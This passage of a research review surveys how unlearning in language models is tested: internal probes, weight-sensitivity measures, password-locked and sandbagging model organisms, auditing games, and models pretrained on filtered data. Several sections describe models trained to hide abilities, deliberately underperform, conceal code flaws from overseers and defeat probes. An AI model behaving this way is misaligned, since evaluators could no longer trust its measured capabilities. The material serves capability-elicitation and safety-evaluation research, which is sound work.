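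*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N* / τ²)

and

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² Var(μ).

Here μ is the average position along that direction for a given answer, *N* measures how widely μ varies across answers, and τ² is the variance of the noise. If *N* is three times τ², the activity carries at least one bit of information about the answer. The output carries no information about the answer if ε is zero, however large *N* is.

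This proves that a model could hide information perfectly, but not that real unlearned models do. *I*(*S*; *R*) is also a flawed measure of knowledge. If every question has one correct answer, activity that only records which question the model is reading determines the answer. A model that never learned any birthplaces would therefore count as knowing them, since anyone with a list of the answers could match them to its activity. Deeb and Roger's definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the weights would differ if the fact were different. Probes can partly avoid it if the researcher tests them on held-out facts.

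Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues did use held-out questions. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a "generative probe", a copy of the model's last step that learns to write out answers from that layer's activity. On TOFU, they trained the probes on 80% of the 400 questions in the forget set and tested them on the rest. For almost all the unlearning methods, the probes recovered more of the answers from inside the model than the model gave in its own replies.

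They found the same on the news articles from MUSE. One question asks what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe a few layers before the end produced 2005 for all three.

In that example, the model may have been able to infer the year without the BBC article, because Elton John and Furnish entered a widely reported civil partnership in December 2005. The TOFU result has a similar weakness, because splitting by question can put the same author on both sides. Applying the same probe to a reference model would show how much of the leakage comes from such guesses and clues.

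### When a probe fails

RMU is the best example of why a failed probe proves little, since other researchers recovered the knowledge that Li and colleagues' linear probes had missed. Generative probes can also reveal knowledge that another test misses, and they don't require retraining the model. Among the methods that Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues compared on the biology part of WMDP, RMU had the lowest letter score, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But RMU leaked substantially more than the other two when they probed for written answers.

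They explain the reversal by saying that a method can spoil a multiple-choice score just by disrupting the order of a few tokens at one point in the output, while the rest of the activity can stay readable. A linear probe that chooses between options has the same weakness.

A failed generative probe wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone either. Generative probes are more capable than linear ones, but the knowledge could still be in a form they can't decode. A probe is also limited to the activity that a particular question produces, so it could miss knowledge that appears only after a different prompt. If text on the subject disrupts the computation before the model retrieves the fact, the answer may never appear in the activity, even though the weights still contain it.

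This matters for methods that train models against probes. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues propose one called PARS, which penalizes a model whenever a generative probe can recover the forget set from its activity. They also test it in several other ways, because a model trained to defeat one kind of probe may defeat only that kind.

The results are more modest than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, PARS achieved perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the results table gives a score of 13.0 for answers that still contain the correct fact, compared with 26.7 before unlearning and 15.6 for the next best method. The introduction also gives 61% for verbatim text and 19% for knowledge as the reductions, compared with SAM, in what the news model regained in relearning. The reductions calculated from the table are about 35% and 10%. After relearning on TOFU, PARS and ordinary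 NPO both scored 20.4.

The TOFU experiments also show that measured leakage depends on how many answers the researchers sample. By the single-answer score, RMU cut leakage by about a third. But when they took 64 random answers to each question, the leakage score was higher for the model unlearned with RMU (96.7) than for the original model (84.3). The unlearned model was more likely to give the fact at least once in a long series of replies, even though it was less likely to give it in any one reply.

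### Targeted change and general collapse

A model can also fail every test of retained knowledge because it has stopped working, which a test of general ability can help reveal. In the project behind *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post about six versions of Llama 3 unlearned with different methods, the researchers tested the models on MMLU as well as on the biology part of WMDP. When they fine-tuned models on unrelated data, they gave the original model matching training as a control.

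Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to separate targeted change from collapse by looking at how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights. For each weight, they calculate how strongly a small change would affect the model's prediction error on a given text, square the result and average it over many texts. This gives a long list of sensitivities, *F*. They then compare the list before and after unlearning:

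shift = ‖*F*(before) − *F*(after)‖ / ‖*F*(before)‖ × 100%.

The bars stand for the list's length when treated as a vector. If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3.5 after, the shift would be 0.5 / 5, or 10%.

TRIAGE measures the shift on three kinds of text: the forget set, material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. The pattern places each model in one of four classes. Here is one method from each class, for Llama 3.1 unlearned on WMDP. (DPO is the preference-training technique that NPO adapts, and RSV is another unlearning method.)

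| Method | Forget set | Same field | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | almost no change |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | partly localized |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | mostly collateral |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | globally destructive |

RMU was the only one of 12 methods classed as partly localized on this model, and that classification is uncertain because the ranges for the forget set (±0.32 points) and the same field (±1.19 points) overlap. The classes also depend on the model. RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, while its effect on Zephyr was mostly collateral.

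Ataee and Triantafillou then gave 11 of the 12 Llama checkpoints the same relearning test. The three that had hardly changed regained almost no accuracy because they had lost so little. The three destructive ones also regained little, at most 1.2 percentage points. The other five regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points.

After gradient ascent, the model's ability to predict even general text collapsed, and a short course of fine-tuning could not repair it. A tester with only the relearning results might mistake this damage for permanent removal of the knowledge. Preventing that mistake is the clearest use of TRIAGE, though an ordinary exam on unrelated subjects would also have revealed the damage, since the destructive methods badly reduced general accuracy too.

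Across the 11 checkpoints, those with larger internal shifts on the forget set tended to recover more after relearning, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Models that lose more accuracy have more to regain, which is a simpler explanation for this correlation than larger internal changes being more superficial.

The paper's other figures support this. Three of the destructive methods reduced accuracy to about chance, a relative drop of 55.1%, so the original model must have scored roughly 56%. RMU had lowered accuracy by 48.4%, or about 27 points, and relearning restored 27.4 points. Adaptive-RMU, a variant, had lost about 30 points and regained 30.2. By this rough calculation, both models recovered everything. DPO had the largest forget-set shift of the five but had lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, so relearning had little to restore.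 Dividing the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost would better test whether the shift is related to how durable the unlearning is.

The link with ordinary behaviour is weak too. DPO caused a shift of 17.82% on text from the same field, but accuracy in the neighbouring exam subjects fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, how selective the change looked inside the model had essentially no correlation with how selective it looked in exam results. The internal measure may be picking up damage that the exams miss, or changes that make no practical difference.

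A small shift can be just as ambiguous. On TOFU and the MUSE news articles, most methods changed the sensitivities very little. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that undoing a small amount of fine-tuning may not require much change, so a method that worked and one that did nothing could produce the same result.

The researchers do not claim that TRIAGE can distinguish removal from suppression. A large shift means the model now responds differently to changes in its weights, but the knowledge might be gone, hidden or stored in another form. They could check that the measure doesn't register a shift when the model hasn't changed, but not whether it identifies the right location, because nobody knows where in these models' weights the knowledge is.

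## Testing the tests on models with a known hidden ability

Most tests of unlearned models share TRIAGE's problem that nobody knows the right answer, so a negative result may only mean that the test is too weak. Chemists check for this with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the test misses the substance in that sample, its negative results on other samples mean little.

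For language models, a positive control is a model with an ability that researchers have hidden on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

### A password as the answer key

To make a password-locked model, the researchers have a strong model and a much weaker one answer the same training problems. They then fine-tune a copy of the strong model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contains the password and the weak model's answers when it doesn't. If asked for 17 × 6, the locked model might answer 102 with the password and 92 without it.

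The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Other unusual sentences might also have unlocked the ability, so most of the weak examples included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby."

The researchers test the model with and without the password. The score without it is what an ordinary test would find, and the score with it shows what the model can really do. They then try to recover the ability without the password and measure how much of the gap they close. If a model solves 10% of problems without the password, 50% with it, and 42% without it after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has closed 32 of the 40 points, or 80% of the gap.

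This only works if the password doesn't supply the ability itself. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can translate French words into English, where the prompt can fairly tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. A sentence about reading carefully contains no mathematics, so the higher score must come from the model.

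### What a few demonstrations restored

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU exam questions. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers, without the password.

On tasks with long answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. In mathematics, fine-tuning brought the score close to what the model achieved with the password. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorize. Reteaching is the main source of false positives in relearning tests, but it is a poor explanation for the mathematics result because one solved problem can't teach a model much mathematics.

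The recovery also spread between subjects. In a model locked on both mathematics and code, demonstrations from one helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. Deeb and Roger later similarly found that retraining unlearned models on some facts brought back others.

In one sanity check, fine-tuning on the weak model's answers unexpectedly raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks, even though locking had trained the model to give those answers. This suggests that training can weaken a lock merely by disturbing the model.

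### Known abilities that fine-tuning missed

Fine-tuning did not always recover the hidden ability. The models still showed it when given the password, so these failures are confirmed false negatives, which makes them more useful than the successes for judging unlearning tests.

Some failures came from poor demonstrations. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than it did but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many answers were used. A tester whose answers are worse than those the unlocked model can give could therefore underestimate its hidden ability. Fine-tuning a locked model on correct reference explanations of faulty code also left it well short of its full ability. It did much better after training on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate, so the style of a demonstration can matter as well as its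 quality.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability when the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and rarely produced a correct answer to reward. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers is correct and the researcher samples 640, there is a 53% chance that none is correct.

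A tester can also train on the wrong task. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability in tests. Two of the models were password-locked. Cedar was locked on many tasks, and training it on one usually raised its scores on others. Oak was locked only on a set of computer-security puzzles. The testers had no time to set up training on those puzzles, so they trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the puzzles and wrongly classified it as harmless.

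After the game, the researchers fine-tuned Oak on a single solved puzzle. This raised its score by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. The test therefore detected the hidden ability but greatly overstated its size. The same kind of training raised some unlocked models' scores by 10 points, so a moderate gain is hard to interpret without a comparison model.

### Harder locks

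A password-locked model that almost any training can unlock is a weak positive control, because even a poor test will detect the hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit breaking, which redirects a model's internal activity away from its normal course, to make some of their password-locked models harder to unlock. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities in that study, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, failed.

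Le and colleagues traced the failure of steering to how the lock works. They measured a model's activity along the direction that separates its locked and unlocked states. In one small model locked on school science questions, the activity was at −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until they moved the activity to about 31, then rose sharply. Setting it to zero, a common way of cancelling a feature, recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap.

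Setting the direction to its unlocked position recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in 11 password-locked models. It worked less well on one of Hofstätter and colleagues' own models (44%) and failed on circuit-broken ones, where later layers undid the change. The direction that opened one kind of lock didn't open another. The bigger obstacle to using this method on unlearned models is that it needs examples of the same model in its unlocked state, which the researchers usually obtained with a password that an unlearned model doesn't have.

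Even 11 successes out of 11 leave the test's failure rate quite uncertain. If the models were independent samples of one kind of lock, a test that failed to open 24% of such locks would still have a 5% chance of opening all 11.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set out to build a better control, a model that can still find flaws in code, hides only the ones its overseer couldn't find alone, and keeps hiding them under pressure. They checked that the ability was still there by reading the model's reasoning trace, which the testers could not see. The final model identified the hard flaws in its trace about as often as the original model did, but left them out of its answers.

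These are the shares of hard flaws that three models reported:

| Test | Original model | Password-locked model | Finke and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Repeated prompting | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, three kinds | 24–32% | 31–61% | 3–8% |

The last column shows a very clear false negative. However, the researchers had trained the model to resist several of these tests, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible. Much longer training on unrelated conversations brought the model's answers back to 40%.

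Fine-tuning can also cause false negatives because it can lower a model's score even when the model has no lock. The original model fell from 71% to between 24% and 32%. A locked model that scored 30% after the same training would seem mostly locked if compared with the original 71%, but it would be doing about as well as the original model did after that training. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate accounts for this because they retrain the original model too.

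Researchers still use Hofstätter and colleagues' models as test cases. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) use both the password-locked and the circuit-broken kind in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. In a separate experiment, they told four ordinary models to answer wrongly, then switched off selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. In all 16 comparisons, this recovered more of the models' ability than switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off random heads measures how much ability a general disturbance can recover, which matters because even training on bad answers can recover some of a locked model's ability.

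### How well fine-tuning predicted other tests

A test can also be useful if it predicts the results of later tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 65 models that had unlearned a hazardous subject, comparing fine-tuning with tests that change only the prompt.

The better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based tests on 64 of the 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied another prompt-based test, which most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A fine-tuning result is therefore a fairly reliable upper estimate of what someone could obtain by prompting, though it was too low for five models in this study.

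The estimate can be far too high. Che and colleagues tested the best version from each of eight unlearning methods. The strongest prompt-based test raised the models' accuracy to between 27% and 39%, while the strongest test that altered the model raised it to between 36% and 71%. The higher figures matter for a company that publishes its weights, but they may greatly overstate the risk for one that only lets people type questions. Reteaching could also explain some of the difference, since the fine-tuning data included text on the subject.

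A tester also can't use an upper estimate to tell which of two models is more vulnerable. Che and colleagues used the results of some tests to estimate the best result that any prompt-based test would achieve on each model. The correlation between estimated and actual results was 0.77 with four prompt-based tests as predictors, and 0.83 when they could also choose from the tests that alter the model. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions explain about 59% and 69% of the variation.

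This gain is useful but modest, and it comes from the whole group of tests that alter the model, not from fine-tuning alone. Some of it may come from having more tests to choose from. Results from fine-tuning on unrelated text did correlate with the prompt-based results, including those of the government test, though the relation was weaker there. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all of them came from one Llama 3 model and 64 were checkpoints from just eight training runs. The study doesn't show whether the relation would hold for a different model or subject.

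### How closely a lock resembles unlearning

The main objection to these positive controls is that deliberately locking a model may not hide an ability in the same way as unlearning does. A test's success or failure on locked models may therefore not predict whether it can detect knowledge that remains after unlearning.

A password-locked model's hidden ability is probably easier to recover than an ability lost some other way. The model practised the ability during the same training that taught it to hide it, and it can follow a simple rule about when to use it. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this keeps the ability more accessible. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about models that hide abilities for reasons of their own.

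Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this worry in small models that learned to apply sequences of invented functions to lists of digits. Some models learned the functions first and were locked later through fine-tuning. Others were locked from the start of their training and took two to four times as much data to unlock, though neither kind of lock held for long. Unlearning also usually comes after a model's original training, so a lock added later may be a fair comparison in this respect.

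But an ability can also be harder to recover from a locked model than from an unlearned one. Finke and colleagues' model was explicitly trained to keep hiding its answers after further fine-tuning, a step most unlearning methods don't include.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, makes the most direct comparison, using the same kind of probe on locked and unlearned models. The probe looks at a model's activity as it reads each option in a multiple-choice question, and picks the option that the model seems to recognize as correct. The baseline is the probe's accuracy on questions that the model can't answer. These are the results for versions of Gemma 2, a Google model:

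| How the knowledge was hidden | Probe accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock | 93% | about 30% |
| Password lock with circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 39% | 35% |

The probe easily passes its positive control on the locked models, so Dingeto treats its low score after RMU as evidence that the knowledge is gone and not merely missing from the answers. That would be reasonable if RMU hid knowledge the way a lock does. But the probe probably missed knowledge that was still in the weights, because both Deeb and Roger and Che and colleagues brought knowledge back after RMU by fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' tests, one RMU model's score rose from 26% to 57%.

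Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger can recover it. This is a much weaker standard than removal from the weights, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the probe. The probe's accuracy on that model fell to the baseline, even though the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when given its trigger.

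Whether a locked ability is easier to recover than an unlearned one therefore depends on the test. Fine-tuning usually works on both ordinary password locks and RMU, while Dingeto's probe works on the locks but fails on RMU. Circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues include among their eight unlearning methods as representation rerouting, is not a good enough stand-in for RMU either. Both methods interfere with a model's internal activity, but the probe could still read the answers after circuit breaking, which it could not do after RMU. An RMU model whose knowledge has come back under fine-tuning is a more relevant positive control for a probe than any password-locked model.

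## Models trained without the subject

Besides a positive control, testers need a negative control, which is a model known to lack the knowledge. If a test seems to detect the knowledge in that model, it must be measuring something else. A reference model trained without the subject can serve as the negative control. Researchers can make one with little compute when the subjects are invented authors, but for a real subject they have to filter the original training data and train a large model from scratch.

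In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained some models with documents on hazardous biology and others without them. The researchers, mostly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, first posted the paper in 2025 and released the models with it. All the models have 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture, and all trained on 550 billion tokens. They differ mainly in whether those tokens included the hazardous documents.

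### A matched set of models

The researchers filtered the text with a list of specialist terms. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part that contains more science. The weak filter was identical in the main part, but in the final part a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless, so the filter removed only 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

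Studies that unlearn a subject from a model's original training can usually compare the result only with the original model. Suppose a method lowers the score on four-option questions from 43% to 35%. The remaining 10 points above chance could be knowledge that the method failed to remove, or they could come from general biology and good guessing. A model trained without the subject shows how much to expect from the second explanation. These are the scores on two versions of the WMDP biosecurity questions, along with an average over four tests of general ability:

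| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

An unlearned version of this model should score about 35% on multiple choice. Lowering its score to 25% would make it worse than a model that had hardly seen the subject.

The filter that looks stricter varies by test, and each test has about a thousand questions, so the differences between the two filters could be due to chance. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The researchers released one model for each combination of filters, so it is hard to separate a filter's effect from random variation in training.

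The models aren't perfectly matched. The filtered models had less text available, so they were trained on some documents twice to reach the same total. On labelled examples, the list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but between 42% and 56% of what it flagged was other material. The strong filter therefore also removed a good deal of ordinary biology, and an unlearned model that had lost only the hazardous knowledge might score somewhat higher than this reference.

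The unfiltered model also had less biosecurity capability to lose than most models. It scored 52.8% on the full set of biosecurity questions, compared with 72.4% for a Llama 3.1 model of similar size. The researchers had stopped training it once it reached about 50%, to save their budget for the filtering experiments.

### Guessing from the options

O'Brien and colleagues excluded almost a third of the 1,273 biosecurity questions from their multiple-choice test because a model might guess those answers without knowing the subject.

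- A. The salt melts.
- B. The yeast gives off carbon dioxide, and the stretchy dough traps the gas in bubbles.
- C. The flour dries out.
- D. The water freezes.

Someone who saw only these options could still pick B, because it is the longest and most detailed. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46% on the full set of biosecurity questions, which is almost twice the chance rate and higher than either filtered model's score.

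To find the guessable questions, the researchers showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time. At least one of them had training data that ended before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers removed these 405 and kept the other 868.

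Some of the removed questions probably tested knowledge as well. A baker could choose B without seeing the question, because the other three options don't happen in rising dough. On the 405 removed questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strong-filter model 49.1%, a drop of 24 points. On the 868 that remained, the drop was less than 9 points. If the removed questions had tested only the ability to spot clues in the wording, dropping biology documents from the training data should hardly have changed the scores on them.

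The cloze test, the second column in the table of scores, deals with the problem differently. The model sees only the question, without the list of options, and the tester measures the probability of each answer separately, with the same kind of length correction as in TOFU. Suppose the model gives each of the 16 tokens in the yeast answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the four tokens in the salt answer a probability of 0.2. Without the correction, salt scores higher, because the whole salt answer has a probability of 0.0016 and the whole yeast answer about 0.000015. With the correction, yeast scores higher, at 0.5 to 0.2. The researchers excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

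On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and filtering removed 42% to 50% of that margin. On the cloze test, it scored only 11 points above chance. The weak filter removed 84% of that margin, and the strong filter removed all of it. The remaining multiple-choice margin may come from comparing the options, or from general biology knowledge that helps rule some out. But the cloze test is harder, so it could miss knowledge that is too weak to make a whole answer probable.

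The filtered models may also have scored low because the filter had removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the models with less practice in the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning two of the models on a large set of exam questions, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weak-filter model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them barely changed, so lack of practice doesn't explain it.

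### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the hazardous subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose slowly and stayed below those of the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers had applied circuit breaking, which redirects a model's internal activity, to the unfiltered model, and that protection failed far sooner. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best methods that change an already trained model.

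This test had no held-out facts. The WMDP questions came from the same collection of papers as the fine-tuning text, so the training could teach some of the answers directly. We would expect a slow rise from a model learning a subject for the first time, and testers can compare its curve with that of an unlearned model.

A second experiment more clearly distinguishes recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the hazardous subject, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the articles had taught the answers, or merely made the models better at taking tests, the filtered models should have improved too. The knowledge that came back must already have been in the circuit-broken models' weights. Earlier relearning tests with generic text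 had usually lacked this comparison with filtered models.

Tests on the filtered models also revealed two false alarms. One came from a test in which the researchers searched for a disturbance to a model's internal activity that would make it answer a small set of practice questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple choice, but not in the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

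The other false alarm came when researchers tried to make filtered models even more ignorant by training them on papers rewritten to contain false information. The scores often went up. False statements can't teach true facts (unless the rewriting left some true ones in), so the researchers think that training on more biology text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If either result had come from an unlearned model, a tester with no reference model for comparison could easily have taken it as a sign of hidden knowledge. This is good evidence for Feng and colleagues' objection that accidental patterns in questions can produce what looks like recovery.

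Resistance to fine-tuning has limits even in a model that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms, and that good text on the subject may be harder to obtain than the computing power.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model trained on no text about the Norwegian author cannot answer a question about where she was born. If the prompt contains her biography, the model can find the answer there, and it may also be able to work out what she should pack for a week at home in January. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the hazardous subject. They had a language model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The models being tested answered each question once without the summary (closed-book) and once with it in the prompt (open-book).

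The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had kept facts out of the models, but they could still read a passage on the subject and use the information in it. A developer who filters the training data and then gives the model a search tool may therefore undo some of the benefit. The researchers note, however, that a person with the same tool could look up the information without the model. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible advantage for companies that keep their weights private, since a filtered model can still work with material on the subject when someone supplies it.

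The test is weaker evidence about reasoning. The researchers designed the questions to be hard for non-experts without the summary and trivial with it, so a model needed little more than reading comprehension. Success shows that a filtered model can still process the subject to some extent, but not that it could combine facts from several papers, notice an error in one of them or make a plan.

By contrast, filtered models with circuit breaking added failed to answer questions even when given summaries that contained the answers. A model that has merely never learned the subject can do this task, so missing facts cannot explain the failure. Circuit breaking must have disrupted the models' handling of any text on the subject, much as Shone and Dunlap found inside one group of unlearned models. The disruption was fragile, since every model could use the summaries again after fine-tuning.

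### Lost ability as extra training compute

Scores on multiple-choice tests rarely fall far below chance, however little a model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a measure without this floor. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried to filter medicine out of the training data while keeping biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models of this size are too weak to show any dangerous ability.

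Rathi and Radford's filter works on single tokens. If a news report on a war includes two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole report, while their classifier marks only the medical words. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the marked words stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never enter the input. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

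Rathi and Radford measured the lost ability using the models' loss (prediction error) on medical articles. They trained a series of unfiltered models and fitted a line that shows how loss falls as training compute grows. They used this line to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by this smaller amount.

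If the unfiltered models' loss is proportional to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is compute, this works out as

slowdown = (filtered model's loss / unfiltered model's loss)^(1/*b*),

where both models have the same compute. Suppose *b* is 0.1. A filtered model with 1.5 times the unfiltered model's loss then has a slowdown of about 58, and one with twice the loss has a slowdown of 1,024. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, a moderate difference in prediction becomes an enormous difference in compute.

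For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because it corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. Compute usually grows with about the square of model size in experiments like these, so the 1.8-billion-weight model would have used only roughly 870 times as much as the smallest one. The exact number is uncertain, but the gap between the two kinds of filter is too large for this to matter much.

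Predicting text is also a slightly unfair test of loss masking, because loss masking directly stops the model from training to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the largest models medical exams as well. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of them. Performance in unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop, though token filtering caused a small loss in biology. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions as at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

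### How quickly medicine comes back

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning. They applied RMU to the unfiltered models to remove medicine, then fine-tuned both these and the filtered models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the original unfiltered model did. For the largest models, the amount of text needed, relative to RMU, was:

| Method | Text needed to match the unfiltered model |
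|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Before this training, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. It then improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. A tester who looked only at the starting scores would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. Relearning speed has no natural threshold, but the filtered models provide a standard of comparison here, and the RMU model clearly falls short of it.

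The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one. A document-filtered model can be a misleading reference because the filter misses medical passages in documents about other things, and the model can learn from them. A tester using only this reference might have concluded that RMU removes most of what filtering keeps out. The comparison with token removal suggests that both models had considerable medical knowledge.

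The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size. Larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, but the share fell faster for RMU. The comparison covers only one unlearning method and measures recovery by how well the models predict text, so it doesn't show how quickly they could answer medical questions again.

Filtered models are also useful for checking probes. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical words from other words, and the probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. A probe that detects a subject in a model's activity is therefore no evidence that the model knows the subject. The probes did much worse on filtered models at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models can distinguish words they trained on from words they did not, which is enough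 to recognize medicine as unfamiliar but not to tell one branch from another.

### Subjects in removable modules

Filtering produces one fixed model, so a developer who wants a version with virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to train twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that provides both versions from one training run. Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the project.

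GRAM adds small groups of neurons to each layer of a model, one group for each subject that a developer may want to remove. If *h* is the input to that part of the layer, the output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*).

*E*₁ is the large general part, which is always on, and the others are the subject modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on text about a subject, the general part and that subject's module make the prediction together. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general part. Most of what is specific to the subject should therefore end up in the module, and deleting the module should remove it.

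Roland and colleagues compared this deletion with data filtering on a set of two million short children's stories with 48 labelled topics. They gave each of four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, its own module in a model with 26 million weights. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered stories, one with none of the four topics and four with one of them each.

They scored each model by the fraction of the unfiltered model's training run needed to reach the same loss. This compute ratio resembles the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. If a filtered model predicts stories about aliens as well as the unfiltered model did at step 7,800 of 10,000, its ratio is 0.78. The results below include MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to assign equal probability to all possible tokens on the forget set.

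| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never trained on because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires simple English and a sense of how stories go, both of which they learn from the other stories. GRAM matches their score to within the margin of error.

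The last column gives the scores after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics. The filtered models' scores rose by 0.09, which is a fair estimate of how much the fine-tuning alone adds. The MaxEnt model finished 0.11 higher than the filtered models, almost matching a model that had never unlearned anything. The gap between MaxEnt and the filtered models is evidence that MaxEnt had retained knowledge of the removed topics.

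DEMix, an older modular design, had a ratio of only 0.26 on the removed topics, but it also scored 0.25 on general stories, so it had learned little overall.

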